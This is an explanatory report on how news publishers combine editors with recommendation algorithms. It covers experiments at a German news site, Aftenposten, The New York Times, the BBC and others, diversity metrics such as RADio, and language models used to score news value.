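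### The Washington Post in 2026

In February 2026 The Washington Post cut about a third of its staff, closing its sports section and shrinking its foreign coverage. Matt Murray, the executive editor, told staff that the paper was still organised too much like the dominant local print newspaper it had once been, and that its search traffic had fallen by nearly half in three years. A few days later the owner, Jeff Bezos, said that reader data shows "what is valuable and where to focus".

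Martin Baron, a former executive editor of the Post, accepted that the paper had serious business problems but said that Bezos had made them much worse. He pointed to Bezos's decision to block an endorsement in the 2024 presidential election, which led many subscribers to cancel. The paper's union argued that further cuts would weaken the paper and drive away more readers.

Bezos's remark does not establish that metrics caused the layoffs. A newspaper that is losing money has to cut costs regardless of its metrics. The data may have influenced which departments were cut, or merely helped management justify choices it had already made. Reader data also couldn't settle the dispute with the critics. If subscribers left because of the endorsement decision, sections they used to read would have lost traffic even if the journalism was as good as before.

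Someone also had to decide what "valuable" meant. A foreign bureau with few readers might be expendable if the aim is more traffic, but worth keeping if it persuades some people to subscribe or informs the public about a war. Journalists at the Post could argue for keeping such a bureau but could not overrule the owner, whereas an editor at the Times who disagreed with Chartbeat could ignore it.

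## What happens when editors and algorithms share the choice of stories?

When Visual Revenue's software recommended a story about Katy Perry over one about a new Pope, the editor at The Sun could ignore the recommendation. Many news sites now let software place some stories itself. In this arrangement, called hybrid curation, editors make some choices or control some inputs, and an algorithm makes the remaining choices.

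Three publishers' systems have been described publicly in unusual detail. A large German news site and Aftenposten, Norway's leading newspaper, tested theirs on randomly chosen visits or readers. The New York Times has explained how its home page works but has released few results.

### One place on a German homepage

*The Editor and the Algorithm*, a working paper by Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), describes an experiment at a German news site with over 20 million visitors a month, no paywall and editors who watched traffic closely. For more than 20 weeks from December 2017, the site let an algorithm choose the fourth story on its homepage during randomly selected visits.

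An editor chose the first three stories on every visit. On control visits, the editor also chose the fourth, which was the same for everybody. On the other visits, the algorithm chose the fourth from the roughly 80 stories that editors had already put on the homepage, typically moving it up ten places. The rest of the page kept its order. A new visit began when a reader reloaded the homepage or had been inactive for half an hour, so regular readers saw both versions many times.

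The method came from Google News. It predicts how interested a reader is in each subject, then picks a story from the subject with the highest prediction. Slightly simplified, the formula is

predicted interest = subject's current share of all clicks × (N × r + G) ÷ (N + G).

N is the number of clicks the site has recorded for this reader, and r is how often the reader has chosen the subject compared with other people. The constant G sets how much weight the current trend gets. Suppose G is 10 and sport is attracting 20 percent of all clicks. For a newcomer, N is zero and the prediction is 20 percent. For a reader with 30 past clicks who chooses sport twice as often as others, the prediction is 0.20 × 70 ÷ 40, or 35 percent. The formula compares subjects, so it does not estimate whether a particular story is important.

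### Who chose better?

Returning readers clicked on the fourth story about 4 percent more often when the algorithm had chosen it than when the editor had. This figure compares each reader's visits under the algorithm with the same reader's visits under the editor, so it leaves out people who came only once. When Claussen and colleagues compared all visits, the algorithm's choices drew 1.1 percent fewer clicks than the editor's. That loss is more relevant to a publisher deciding whether to let the algorithm choose the fourth story on every visit.

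The algorithm needed data on a reader's earlier visits to outperform the editor. The editor's choices drew more clicks from readers with up to three earlier visits on record. The algorithm moved ahead at around five visits, and at 50 its stories drew 18.5 percent more clicks. Further visits added little. About a third of all visits came from readers with at least 50 earlier visits, and about two-fifths came from readers with five or fewer. The site recognised people by browser cookies, so it treated a regular reader with a new phone as a new visitor.

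For readers with typical tastes, the algorithm matched the editor even when it had only other people's clicks. It did worse than the editor for new readers with unusual tastes, but improved more as their data accumulated.

A programming error showed how quickly personal data goes out of date. Someone had fixed the year as 2017 in the code, so from 1 to 6 January 2018 the algorithm received no new personal data and relied on data from December. Clicks on its choices fell to 11 percent below clicks on the editor's. The drop was smaller for readers with longer histories.

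The researchers also tested whether people click on a story just because they are told it is for them. They showed 1,413 German internet users a list of headlines, picked one at random, and labelled it "Recommended for you", labelled it as the editor's choice, or left it unlabelled. The labels made no difference to clicks. This makes it more likely that the gain on the real site came from a better match between stories and readers.

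Editors did relatively well on days of surprising news. In early 2018, while German parties were negotiating a coalition, the algorithm's lead on political stories shrank by 12 percent on days when searches for "grand coalition" spiked and by 62 percent on days when searches for "resignation" spiked. On sport, the algorithm was roughly level with the editor but fell clearly behind on days when interest in German gold medals at the Winter Olympics peaked. Across all subjects, it also fell behind on the 20 percent of days when demand for at least one subject was unusually high. An editor who sees a minister resign knows at once that readers will want the story, whereas the site updated its predictions for each reader only once a day.

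Clicks are a somewhat unfair test for the editor, who may have put an important story in fourth place knowing that it would be less popular. Claussen and colleagues think this matters little, because the site's editors mostly promoted the subjects that readers clicked on. But if an editor cared about something other than clicks, the results would overstate how much better the algorithm is than the editor, even at predicting clicks.

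### Choosing by visit

The editor and the algorithm did better with different readers, so a site could get more clicks by choosing between them according to the reader. Suppose that 1,000 newcomers click on the editor's story 30 times and the algorithm's 24 times, while 1,000 regulars click on the editor's 30 times and the algorithm's 35 times. The editor alone gets 60 clicks and the algorithm alone gets 59. Showing newcomers the editor's choice and regulars the algorithm's would get 65, or 8 percent more than the editor alone, even though the algorithm gets fewer clicks overall.

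In the journal version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) put the gain from the best combination of editor and algorithm at up to 13 percent. This is a calculated upper limit, so it measures something different from the working paper's 4 percent average and its 18.5 percent for readers with 50 visits. Both versions reach the same main conclusions. The algorithm can get more clicks on average, but editors do relatively better when personal data is scarce or preferences vary more. A Carnegie Mellon University press release, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023), reports that veteran editors did better against the algorithm than less experienced ones.

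The case for removing editors is much weaker. The working paper estimates that automating the whole homepage would bring in about $18,000 a month in advertising, compared with a cost of about $7,200 for a data scientist. This assumes that a 3.75 percent gain (the 4 percent figure before rounding) would apply to all of the site's clicks, including those of one-time visitors, for whom the algorithm did badly. The experiment also tested only the fourth place on the homepage, which received about 3 percent of the site's clicks, and editors had chosen every story on that page.

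### A narrower range of topics

The algorithm narrowed the range of topics individual readers chose. Claussen and colleagues measured this by taking the share of a reader's clicks that went to each broad subject, such as politics or sport, squaring each share and adding up the results. Someone who divides their clicks equally among four subjects scores 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, while someone who reads about only one scores 1. Scores were about 6 percent higher under the algorithm. The gap widened as readers kept coming back, and it was larger for people whose reading had been narrow before the experiment.

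These scores cover only clicks on the fourth place, so they don't measure how much a person's reading narrowed overall. The average score was already about 0.75, probably because most people clicked on that place only a few times. But the algorithm could plausibly have caused the effect, since it was designed to show people more of the subjects they had chosen before.

### Aftenposten's formula

Aftenposten lets software choose the stories for much more of the page. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026) describe its system in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*. Three of the six researchers work for Schibsted, the newspaper's owner.

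The front page is one long list that readers scroll through. Editors keep control of several things:

- They place the first four stories by hand, along with three or four others further down.
- They choose the pool of stories that the software may use, following rules such as a minimum number of opinion pieces.
- Journalists give each story a news value, a number for its importance, when they publish it.
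- Editors can override the rules for placing stories.

The software orders the rest, up to 90 percent of the page. Before the test it gave each story three scores from 0 to 100. Popularity depends on recent clicks, and performance on the story's click-through rate on the front page. Recency combines the time of publication with the journalists' news value. The new version added a fourth score, an estimate of how relevant the story is to the particular reader. The formula is a weighted average:

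score = (w₁ × popularity + w₂ × recency + w₃ × performance + w₄ × personal relevance) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄).

The table gives the weights before and after the change, and scores for two invented stories, one about a public inquiry and one about a celebrity.

| | Popularity | Recency | Performance | Personal relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| New weights | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
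| Inquiry story | 40 | 90 | 40 | 95 |
| Celebrity story | 80 | 40 | 70 | 20 |

Under the old weights, the inquiry story scores 20 + 22.5 + 10 = 52.5 and the celebrity story scores 40 + 10 + 17.5 = 67.5, so every reader sees the celebrity story first. Under the new weights, this reader's interest in public affairs reverses the order. The inquiry story scores 16 + 18 + 8 + 19 = 61 and the celebrity story scores 32 + 8 + 14 + 4 = 58. For a reader with the opposite tastes, whose personal scores are 20 for the inquiry story and 95 for the celebrity story, the celebrity story would rank first, with 73 to the inquiry story's 46.

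The new score is 80 percent of the old score plus 20 percent of the personal score. A story therefore overtakes another only if its lead in personal relevance is more than four times its deficit under the old formula. The inquiry story was 15 points behind, so it needed a lead of more than 60, and it had 75. Personal scores only go up to 100, so a story that is 25 or more points behind another cannot overtake it for any reader.

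A team that included a deputy manager from the news desk chose these weights by judgement. It kept the personal share low so that readers wouldn't miss major news outside their usual interests. But only the recency score includes journalists' judgement, and its weight fell from 25 to 20 percent. The scores that make up the other 80 percent all depend on what people click. Editors' influence comes mainly from choosing the pool and placing stories by hand.

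The personal score comes from matrix factorization, a technique that finds patterns in which people clicked on which stories. If a reader has clicked on many of the same stories as some other subscribers, the model gives a high score to other stories those subscribers clicked on. Aftenposten retrains the model every three hours on the past 21 days of clicks. The training data leaves out stories with fewer than 100 clicks, so the model has little data on new stories.

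### A month of personal scores

From 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024, Aftenposten randomly divided about 58,000 subscribers who used its mobile service into two equal groups. One group kept the old ranking and the other got the new one. The analysis covered only stories that the software had placed.

The click-through rate rose from 52.4 to 60.1 percent, a relative increase of 14.6 percent, but clicks per reader over the month rose by only 1.2 percent, from 11.79 to 11.92. The average number of stories shown on a reader's screen fell by 11.7 percent, from 22.5 to 19.8. If readers had clicked as often as before, this fall would still have raised the click-through rate by about 13 percent, so most of the improvement came from people scrolling less.

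These click-through rates are remarkably high, and 22 displays a month is remarkably few for a subscriber to a daily newspaper. The researchers excluded stories that editors placed and stories that nobody clicked on, though they expected the second exclusion to make only a slight difference. The comparison between the groups is more informative than the absolute figures.

Holzleitner and colleagues interpret the reduced scrolling as a sign that readers found something interesting sooner and with less effort. This is reasonable, and the effect was largest among the most active readers, for whom displays fell by almost 19 percent. But people also learn from headlines they don't click on. A subscriber who stops scrolling earlier may miss the news that a local hospital is closing, which they could have learned from a headline in a second.

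Readers did not seem to regret their extra clicks immediately. The share of clicks that ended within five seconds, or before readers had scrolled through a tenth of the article, stayed at 1.5 percent. Average time on an article rose from 103 to 105 seconds, while the proportion read hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the personal scores did not work like clickbait. The figures are evidence against the crudest kind, where people leave as soon as they see the article, but they can't be used to identify articles that people read for two minutes and later consider a waste of time.

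The spread of topics became more even under the new ranking. Holzleitner and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when every section of the newspaper gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one section gets everything. The index fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for stories displayed and from 0.552 to 0.542 for clicks. The most popular fifth of stories received about 84 percent of an average reader's clicks, compared with about 88 percent under the old ranking. Across the whole group, the new ranking displayed 245 different stories on an average day, while the old one displayed 142.

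A more even spread did not mean more civic news. The Oslo section fell from third to eighth in number of displays, and the politics section dropped out of the top ten. Football entered the top ten, and the newspaper's magazine rose from fifth to third. The home and foreign news sections stayed at the top and presumably carried a lot of political coverage. Still, an editor who cared about local democracy might not welcome these changes, even though they are an improvement by the Gini index.

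Aftenposten kept the personalised ranking after the test. No earthquake, outbreak of war or similar event happened during those 34 days, so the test can't show how the system would handle the kind of day on which German editors had the advantage.

### Did personalisation narrow or broaden people's reading?

The German researchers found that personalisation made reading less diverse, while the Norwegian study found the opposite. One reason is that the two studies compared personalisation with different baselines. The German algorithm replaced the choices of an editor, who could deliberately mix subjects. At Aftenposten, the personal scores modified a formula that gave three-quarters of its weight to other readers' clicks. A ranking like that shows everyone the same few popular stories, so almost any attention to individual tastes will spread clicks more widely.

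Another difference is that Claussen and colleagues measured diversity for each reader, while Holzleitner and colleagues measured it for each test group as a whole. Suppose two readers, Anna and Bjørn, each read ten stories from a popularity ranking, eight about sport and two about politics. After personalisation, Anna reads nine about sport and one about politics, and Bjørn does the reverse. Measured for each reader, diversity has fallen, because each reader's concentration has risen from 0.68 to 0.82. Measured for the group, diversity has risen, because sport and politics now get ten reads each instead of 16 and four.

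Personalisation could therefore have narrowed many Aftenposten subscribers' reading while broadening the reading of subscribers as a group. The larger number of different stories on display doesn't rule this out, because randomly shuffling the page for each subscriber would probably have raised that number too.

The difference matters for the public interest. A newspaper that wants all its stories to find some readers should look at its readers as a group, but one that wants each citizen to come across both politics and culture has to look at individuals, which Aftenposten could do with the data it collected. The amount of personalisation may also matter, since the German algorithm could choose the fourth story freely, while personal relevance made up only a fifth of Aftenposten's score.

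### The New York Times home page

The New York Times has about 250 new stories a day and room for 50 to 60 on its home page. In 2019 it was already using an algorithm for its Editors' Picks section. Editors chose about 30 stories a day, and the algorithm learned which ones drew clicks in different places, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The journalistic newsfeed* (2019). By October 2024 algorithms were helping to fill nearly half of the home page. Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the newspaper, explains how in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024).

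The page consists of modules, or blocks of related stories. An algorithm fills a module in three steps:

1. **Pooling.** Editors choose the eligible stories by hand or set rules that collect them automatically.
2. **Ranking.** The software puts the stories in order, often with a contextual bandit, a bandit that also uses information about the reader, such as location or reading history. It can combine the bandit's results with a measure of editorial importance.
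3. **Finishing.** The software applies the newsroom's rules, for example by moving down stories that the reader has already opened or has seen several times.

The pool limits what the other two steps can do, because the algorithm can't promote a story that the editors have excluded. For "In Case You Missed It", a module below the Opinion section, editors picked the pool and the software left out anything the reader had read in the past 30 days, according to Digiday's *How publishers are experimenting with more homepage personalization sections*.

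A Japanese experiment that Holzleitner and colleagues describe suggests that a stricter pool of articles can even help a business. Iizuka and colleagues (2021) found that low-quality articles in the country's most popular news app often got many clicks, but readers tended not to finish them. When the app recommended only high-quality articles to some users, those users clicked more and the advertisements beside the articles produced more sales.

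The Times measures editorial importance in two ways. Editors can rank the stories in the pool themselves, or the software can infer importance from how long a story has stayed in prominent positions on the home page. The second method saves work, but researchers found that popular stories tended to keep their places longer on many British and American home pages. If that also happens at the Times, the software could rate a story as important partly because it got many clicks. Yang's account leaves out how much weight importance gets, so outsiders can't tell how often it outweighs the bandit's ranking.

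### Pins, boosts and exposure minimums

The technical team had to build several new tools with editors before the newsroom was comfortable letting an algorithm arrange the features module, one of the most widely read parts of the home page. Editors worried that some stories would get too little exposure, and they couldn't easily see what readers were being shown.

A pin keeps a story at the top for all readers until an editor removes the pin. This suits a major announcement, but an editor who forgets about a pin can leave an old story there all afternoon. A boosted story also starts at the top, but it moves down at a rate that editors have set, until the bandit takes over. If the rate were one place an hour, a story boosted at 8 a.m. would be third by 10 a.m., and the bandit would soon rank it by its results.

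An exposure minimum guarantees that a story will be shown a certain number of times before the algorithm can demote it. The team added it to reassure editors, particularly about less popular stories. Yang acknowledges that higher minimums can reduce overall engagement. The Times sets the level by running A/B tests and discussing it with the newsroom.

An invented example shows how guaranteeing every story a minimum number of displays can reduce clicks. Ten stories share 100,000 displays. The best has a click-through rate of 4 percent, and the average for all ten is 2 percent. If the best story got every display, it would produce 4,000 clicks. With a minimum of 1,000 displays per story, the first 10,000 displays bring 200 clicks, and the remaining 90,000 go to the best story and bring 3,600. The total is 3,800, a loss of 5 percent. A minimum of 5,000 brings 3,000 clicks, a loss of 25 percent.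 The real loss would be smaller, because a bandit algorithm has to show each story sometimes anyway to find out which is best.

The minimum gives readers a chance to notice a story, but it can't make them read it. At a click-through rate of half a percent, 1,000 guaranteed displays would attract about five readers. The minimum also doesn't help stories outside the pool.

Other tools control how often the page changes for each reader. At first, the software replaced a story once someone had seen it several times without clicking. The page could change too fast for frequent visitors, while occasional visitors kept seeing the same old stories. The Times now doesn't count repeat displays that come too close together, and it replaces a story after a set period even if the reader has seldom visited. Editors use tests to help them choose both intervals.

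The filter for stories already read caused a different problem. Reporters had read their own articles, so they couldn't find them on the home page. The Times built a browser extension that shows editors every eligible story and the different versions of the page in current tests. Mistrust of this kind can hold up a project. *Bridging the tech-editorial gap*, a study of two Scandinavian news organisations, found that clashes between developers' focus on performance and journalists' values delayed the introduction of recommenders.

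The features module switched permanently to the new system in spring 2024. Editors then had to make a third fewer daily updates, and Yang reports that engagement rose as stories with a longer shelf life got more time on the page. Yang gives no figure for the increase in engagement and doesn't separate the effects of pins, boosts and minimums.

During major events, editors can also add a module of secondary stories that an algorithm fills, while they still choose the main stories near the top. This division of work fits the German results. Software can sort many background articles for different readers, while editors decide which news is the surprise of the day. The New York Times similarly promises readers "a shared news judgment" on the most important news in its help page *Personalization*, updated in December 2023.

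Yang said the next thing to test was reordering whole modules using editorial importance, engagement and personal data. This would be a larger change than any in the features module, because an algorithm could then affect whether readers see world news before recipes. In *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*, Tani (2026) reports a more recent change, which affects what people find when they search rather than what the home page shows them. In August 2026, a small share of visitors were getting a new AI-powered search page.

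The newspaper's product review site, Wirecutter, applies similar controls to a weekly email, as product manager Anil Chitrapu explains in *How NYT Wirecutter shipped a personalized newsletter in 4 weeks*. The algorithm chooses from a pool small enough for editors to recognise every recommendation. If it can't put together a strong selection for a reader, that person gets no email that week. A homepage can't follow this rule because it always has to show something.

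### Were readers better off?

None of the three publishers reports a direct measure of reader welfare. The German study counted clicks and estimated what they were worth in advertising. Aftenposten also measured reading time, scrolling and the spread of topics. The Times reports higher engagement. Wirecutter aims for good reading sessions rather than a high click-through rate, but it still judges those sessions by what readers do.

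Return visits would have been better evidence, since coming back usually takes a new decision. Holzleitner and colleagues report that in 2010 Google News compared its previous recommender with the method that the German site later used, in a test on 10,000 users. Clicks on recommended stories rose by 30 percent, but clicks on the homepage as a whole did not, so the recommendations had apparently taken clicks from other stories. Yet people visited the site 14 percent more often, which suggests they found it more useful.

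The German experiment couldn't have detected such an effect. It assigned each visit separately to the editor or the algorithm, so every regular reader experienced a mixture of the two. If the algorithm made someone fonder of the site, or slowly put them off it, the change would have affected both kinds of visit. Aftenposten kept each subscriber in the same group for the whole month, so it could have compared the two groups' return visits or asked subscribers in each group what they thought.

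A survey would have been practical. If 5 percent of Aftenposten's roughly 28,000 readers in each group had answered, the newspaper would have had about 1,400 replies per group. That is enough to reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points or more in the share who felt their time was well spent.

Holzleitner and colleagues treat increased engagement as a sign of loyalty, but acknowledge that they haven't measured cancellations and would need a much longer test to do so. If 2 percent of subscribers normally left each month, one month's data from groups of this size could reliably detect a change in that rate only if it were about a sixth or more. Personal scores that raised clicks by 1.2 percent are unlikely to have changed cancellations that much in their first month.

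## Can news values be turned into measures that a recommender can use?

Publishers can count clicks and cancellations, but the BBC's royal charter gives it aims that are harder to measure, such as helping people understand the world, supporting learning and reflecting all of the United Kingdom's nations and regions. The BBC uses recommenders across many of its services, and its data scientists know of no established metrics for these aims.

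The BBC's task is in one respect easier than a social media platform's, because its recommenders choose only from what it has made or commissioned, and every item has already met its editorial standards. A recommender can still select or place those items badly, for example by promoting one side of an argument or putting a distressing report where children will see it.

### How BBC editors test a recommender

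The BBC asks editors to judge the recommendations directly:

1. Editors compile a set of difficult items, such as political, legally sensitive or distressing stories.
2. A prototype makes recommendations from a sample of content that includes them.
3. Editors score individual recommendations in a web tool and add comments.
4. Data scientists adjust the model and add rules that block some content or move it up or down.
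5. They repeat the process until the scores reach a threshold. The recommender must then stay above a quality threshold for several weeks in a row before the public sees it.

Editors can therefore reject a bad recommendation without defining what makes it bad. But they can check only a sample, and their scores matter mainly before launch. As of 2023, the BBC still judged its live recommenders by click-through rate, which it acknowledged was naive. If two versions pass the editors' threshold, the one with more clicks will look better, even if the editors preferred the other.

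### Who turns a principle into code?

Jonathan Stray, who led the 2022 survey of how to build human values into recommenders, argues that written principles are not enough to specify how a news recommender should behave. Technical specialists have to translate them into software, and they make important decisions about values in doing so.

An engineer could turn the BBC's duty to be impartial, for example, into a measure in several ways. The recommender could show each party's politicians equally often, in proportion to the party's share of the vote, or in the same balance as the newsroom's output that day. All three are defensible readings of "impartial", but they would produce different feeds.

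Stray proposes that journalists and engineers jointly create metrics, datasets, feedback methods and evaluation protocols, which are kinds of tools engineers already use. These are more precise than principles, and journalists can help make them without knowing how to design an algorithm. The BBC already has versions of the last three: a dataset (its difficult items), a feedback method (its rating tool) and an evaluation protocol (its weeks above the threshold). It lacks a metric that software could calculate for millions of recommendations without an editor.

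### Diversity for what?

Most research on turning news values into metrics has focused on diversity. The usual technical measure is the average difference between the items in a list. By that standard, a list containing a football report, a recipe and a budget story is more diverse than a list of three columns that disagree about the budget.

Natali Helberger, of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, argues that the right kind of diversity depends on what a publisher thinks democracy requires. Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, a paper that Helberger co-wrote, summarise four models:

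- **Liberal.** Citizens know best what they need, so the recommender should follow their interests. A diet of cat videos is acceptable if readers choose it freely, though they should hear about major issues at election time.
- **Participatory.** Citizens have a duty to take part in public life. They should all learn about the same important topics, in articles that suit their reading ability.
- **Deliberative.** Citizens should weigh competing arguments, so the recommender gives different views equal space and favours a calm tone.
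- **Critical.** The powerful already dominate debate, so the recommender promotes marginalised people and views, including angry ones.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the four models inherently better than the others and leave the choice to each publisher. They propose five measures, and the table shows the target they set for each measure under each model. A dash means they set no target.

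| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: match to the reader's usual topics | close | loose | – | – |
| Fragmentation: difference between the news events shown to different readers | high | low | low | – |
| Activation: strength of emotion | – | medium | low | high |
| Representation: balance of viewpoints | – | as in society | equal | reversed |
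| Alternative Voices: presence of people from minority groups | – | medium | – | high |

If a publisher asks for "more diversity" without choosing a model of democracy, the request could mean opposite things. For example, a publisher that follows a liberal model would welcome personalisation that sends each reader to a different specialist subject, but one that follows a deliberative model would worry about it.

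### Measuring one list of recommendations

The first versions of these measures used different scales, and most ignored the order of a list. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that puts all five on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. Each measure is a distance between two sets of shares. Representation, for example, compares each viewpoint's share of the recommended list with its share of the pool of available articles.

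Suppose 70 percent of the political articles in the pool feature the government and 30 percent the opposition. A reader sees four of them, the first two about the government and the last two about the opposition. A simple count gives an even split. RADio weights each article by 1 divided by its rank, because readers are less likely to look further down. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to 2.08. The two government articles account for 1.5 of that, or 72 percent.

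The distance is

distance = √[H(M) – (H(P) + H(Q)) ÷ 2].

P stands for the target shares, Q for the list's weighted shares and M for the average of the two. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. It is the sum of each share multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Two equal shares have an entropy of 1, and a single share of 100 percent has an entropy of 0.

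If the target is an equal split, P is 50/50, Q is 72/28 and M is 61/39. The distance is √[0.965 – (1 + 0.855) ÷ 2], or about 0.19. The table compares the same list with three targets.

| Target | Government/opposition | Distance, ignoring order | Distance, weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the pool (participatory) | 70/30 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Equal (deliberative) | 50/50 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Reversed (critical) | 30/70 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

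When the order of the articles is taken into account, the list is almost perfect for a participatory publisher and poor for a critical one. Moving the two opposition articles to the top would swap those results. The formula doesn't favour either model, and *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses the framework, notes that its scores are not inherently "good" or "bad".

Averaging the distances of individual lists can also mislead. The 2020 paper says that balance matters across all recommendations rather than within each list, but its overall score is an average over lists. If half of all readers saw only government articles and half saw only opposition ones, the recommendations as a whole would match a target of equal shares, but the average distance would still be 0.56.

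### What the software actually counts

Software also has to detect viewpoints, emotions and minority groups in the text, and it does so crudely. In a test on Microsoft News articles, the RADio framework estimated emotion with a standard tool that scores how positive or negative a text is, and viewpoints by the political figures an article mentions. An article that attacks a party therefore counts towards that party's share.

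Their method for Alternative Voices is cruder still. It treats a person in an article as a minority voice if the software can't link the name to a Wikipedia page. It therefore counts an unknown accountant from the majority as a minority voice, but not a cabinet minister from an ethnic minority.

A distance also doesn't show whether a list has too much of something or too little. If minority voices make up 20 percent of the people in the pool, a list with none scores 0.33, and so does a list with 57 percent. A critical publisher wants a high score on this measure. But if software started from a list with 10 percent minority voices and raised the score in small steps, it would begin by removing them. The 2020 version was a ratio, which distinguished too few from too many.

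The same label can refer to different measures in different studies. In *Democratizing News Recommenders*, Representation and Alternative Voices both concern frames, the angles from which articles present an issue. Representation compares the frames in a recommendation list with those in the whole collection, while Alternative Voices compares them with those in the reader's history. Neither measure depends on who is speaking, so a publisher could not compare an Alternative Voices score calculated this way with one from RADio's original test.

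Vrijenhoek and colleagues admit many of these weaknesses. They call the measures simplifications of ideas that social scientists have disputed for decades, and note that a comparison with the pool can't reveal a bias in the pool itself. They intend RADio to help developers evaluate their systems, not to set thresholds for how diverse a list must be. *RADio-* (2024), a simplified version, reports that even evaluation was difficult in practice because the original code was slow and hard to interpret.

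### Favouring fresh news at a Dutch newspaper

Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch financial newspaper, is one of the few news organisations that have tested such values on live readers. In *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020), Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, who worked for its parent company, first compared the newspaper's recommender with the five articles that editors highlighted on the front page. In a month-long test with 115 readers, the editors' five places featured 30 percent of each day's articles. A single reader's top five recommendations covered only 12 percent, but all the readers' recommendations together covered 77 percent. As at Aftenposten, personalisation can spread attention across the newspaper without giving each reader a wider selection.

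Discussions with journalists, developers and data scientists then produced two values, fresh news and surprise, that seemed important and feasible. The team tested only the first, which it called "dynamism", partly because it was easy to build and unlikely to spoil the recommendations. The researchers had measured dynamism as the share of a list that changes between updates. In the trial, they increased it by favouring recent articles. Half of an article's score came from the usual prediction of whether the reader would click, and half from how recently the newspaper had published it.

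The test ran in late 2019 with 1,108 long-term readers who volunteered. The lists changed more, as intended. Accuracy, measured by how high the recommender had ranked the articles that people went on to click, fell by about 2 percent in one section of the site and 5 percent in another, and rose by 4 percent in a third. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Lu and colleagues conclude that a publisher can add an editorial value without losing accuracy.

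The test was too mild to support such a broad conclusion. Each article's recency score came from a formula that counted hours from the start of the trial. Early on, being a day newer than another article raised the score noticeably, but by the tenth day it added less than a tenth as much. The team had also chosen the equal weights because they worked best on past reading data, so clicks helped decide how much influence the editorial value would have. And freshness is one of the easiest values to reconcile with clicks, since readers of a financial newspaper tend to want new information.

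### Putting better articles first

Gunosy, the Japanese news app whose experiment Holzleitner and colleagues described, tested a value that did conflict with clicks. Iizuka, Seki and Kato (2021), in *The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption*, counted an article as high-quality only if three in-house experts all agreed that it was credible, accurate and decently expressed, with a headline that matched the text. The experts listed 537 such articles from one month. The app then put articles from the list in the top three places for a random half of the test users and kept the usual ranking for the rest.

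Only the top three places changed, and clicks on articles fell by 3 percent on iPhones and 4 percent on Android phones, contrary to the account by Holzleitner and colleagues. But advertising sales per user rose by 4 and 6 percent respectively.

Iizuka and colleagues suggest that people may trust the app more when they see good articles, or that poor articles may distract them from the advertisement in fourth place. The change probably served readers well if it raised their trust, but it may not have if they just found the top three articles dull and moved on to the advertisement. The app didn't survey readers, so the trial shows that quality can pay, but not that readers preferred it.

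### Which values get built

Both trials used a value that the company could define quickly and defend commercially. This seems to be common. *Where are the Values?* (Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 183 news recommender papers that dealt with more than accuracy, found through a search in April 2022, and identified 40 values. Diversity came up in 62 papers, recency in 39 and location in 19, but democracy in only ten, objectivity in six and credibility in two.

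Software can read the time and place of publication from an article's data, but no field in that data records objectivity. This probably explains much of the difference. It doesn't explain all of it, since privacy is also technically tractable and came up in only nine papers.

Papers that discuss a value often don't measure it. Bauer and colleagues found that standard accuracy measures dominated even among the papers they selected. Of the papers that developed algorithms, 34 addressed diversity, but only 11 papers in the whole review used the most common measure of diversity. Five papers relied on interviews, and only one of those interviewed news readers. A researcher can therefore claim to have built a more diverse recommender when the only evidence is that it still predicts clicks well.

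Shared datasets encourage this, because they record clicks and seldom record what editors or readers valued. For the RecSys Challenge 2024, teams used data from a Danish newspaper to predict which articles people would click. *D-RDW* (2025) used the same data but set a target mix of articles first, then ranked recommenders by how close they came to the scores that mix would produce. The most varied list therefore doesn't automatically win, and a publisher has to state how much variety it wants.

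Commercial pressure inside companies also affects the choice. In *Balancing Needs and Values*, van Es and Nguyen (2026) ran workshops and interviews with journalists, editors and technical staff at a leading Dutch online news platform. The staff tended to prioritise technical features that suited immediate business goals. Van Es and Nguyen attribute this to practical constraints rather than ill will or a lack of interest in other values. Some staff also misunderstood how recommenders work, which would make it hard for them to notice when a value had been dropped from the design.

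### Language models as judges of news value

Objectivity and depth are hard to measure with word counts and publication times, but a language model can score an article on both. At Aftenposten, journalists enter a news value for each story, which would be impractical for a service that takes in thousands of articles a day from elsewhere.

*LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on trade articles about the use of AI in newsrooms. The models' instructions described four news values: timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal. The models looked for examples that might make a story and rated each from 1 to 5. Three of the researchers rated 75 examples for comparison.

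The best model came within one point of the average human rating 92 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who always answered 3 would be within one point of every average from 2 to 4. The models tended to give higher ratings than people did, and all five had a larger squared error than if they had given every example the average human score. They put the examples in a partly correct order, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.52, so adjusting their scale would have reduced the error.

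The team then ran one model on new articles for a week, and a reporter who covered the subject rated 20 of the examples it found. The model gave a top rating (4 or 5) to half of the examples that the reporter rated that highly, and the reporter agreed with half of the model's top ratings. The model overrated vague descriptions of clever technology and underrated concrete projects that had changed how a newsroom worked. Three of the 20 examples were new to the reporter and rated highly by both. Each daily run cost about 15 cents, so the model could be a useful source of tips, but it would be a poor way to decide what readers see.

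The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had models score whole articles. In its study, *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025), 27 editors and eight models rated 30 articles for depth, diversity, relevance across borders and a forward-looking approach. The paper's lists show that two of the models chose four of the editors' top five articles, though the paper reports this overlap as 75 percent. Random choice would match fewer than one on average, so these two models had clearly picked up some of the editors' judgement.

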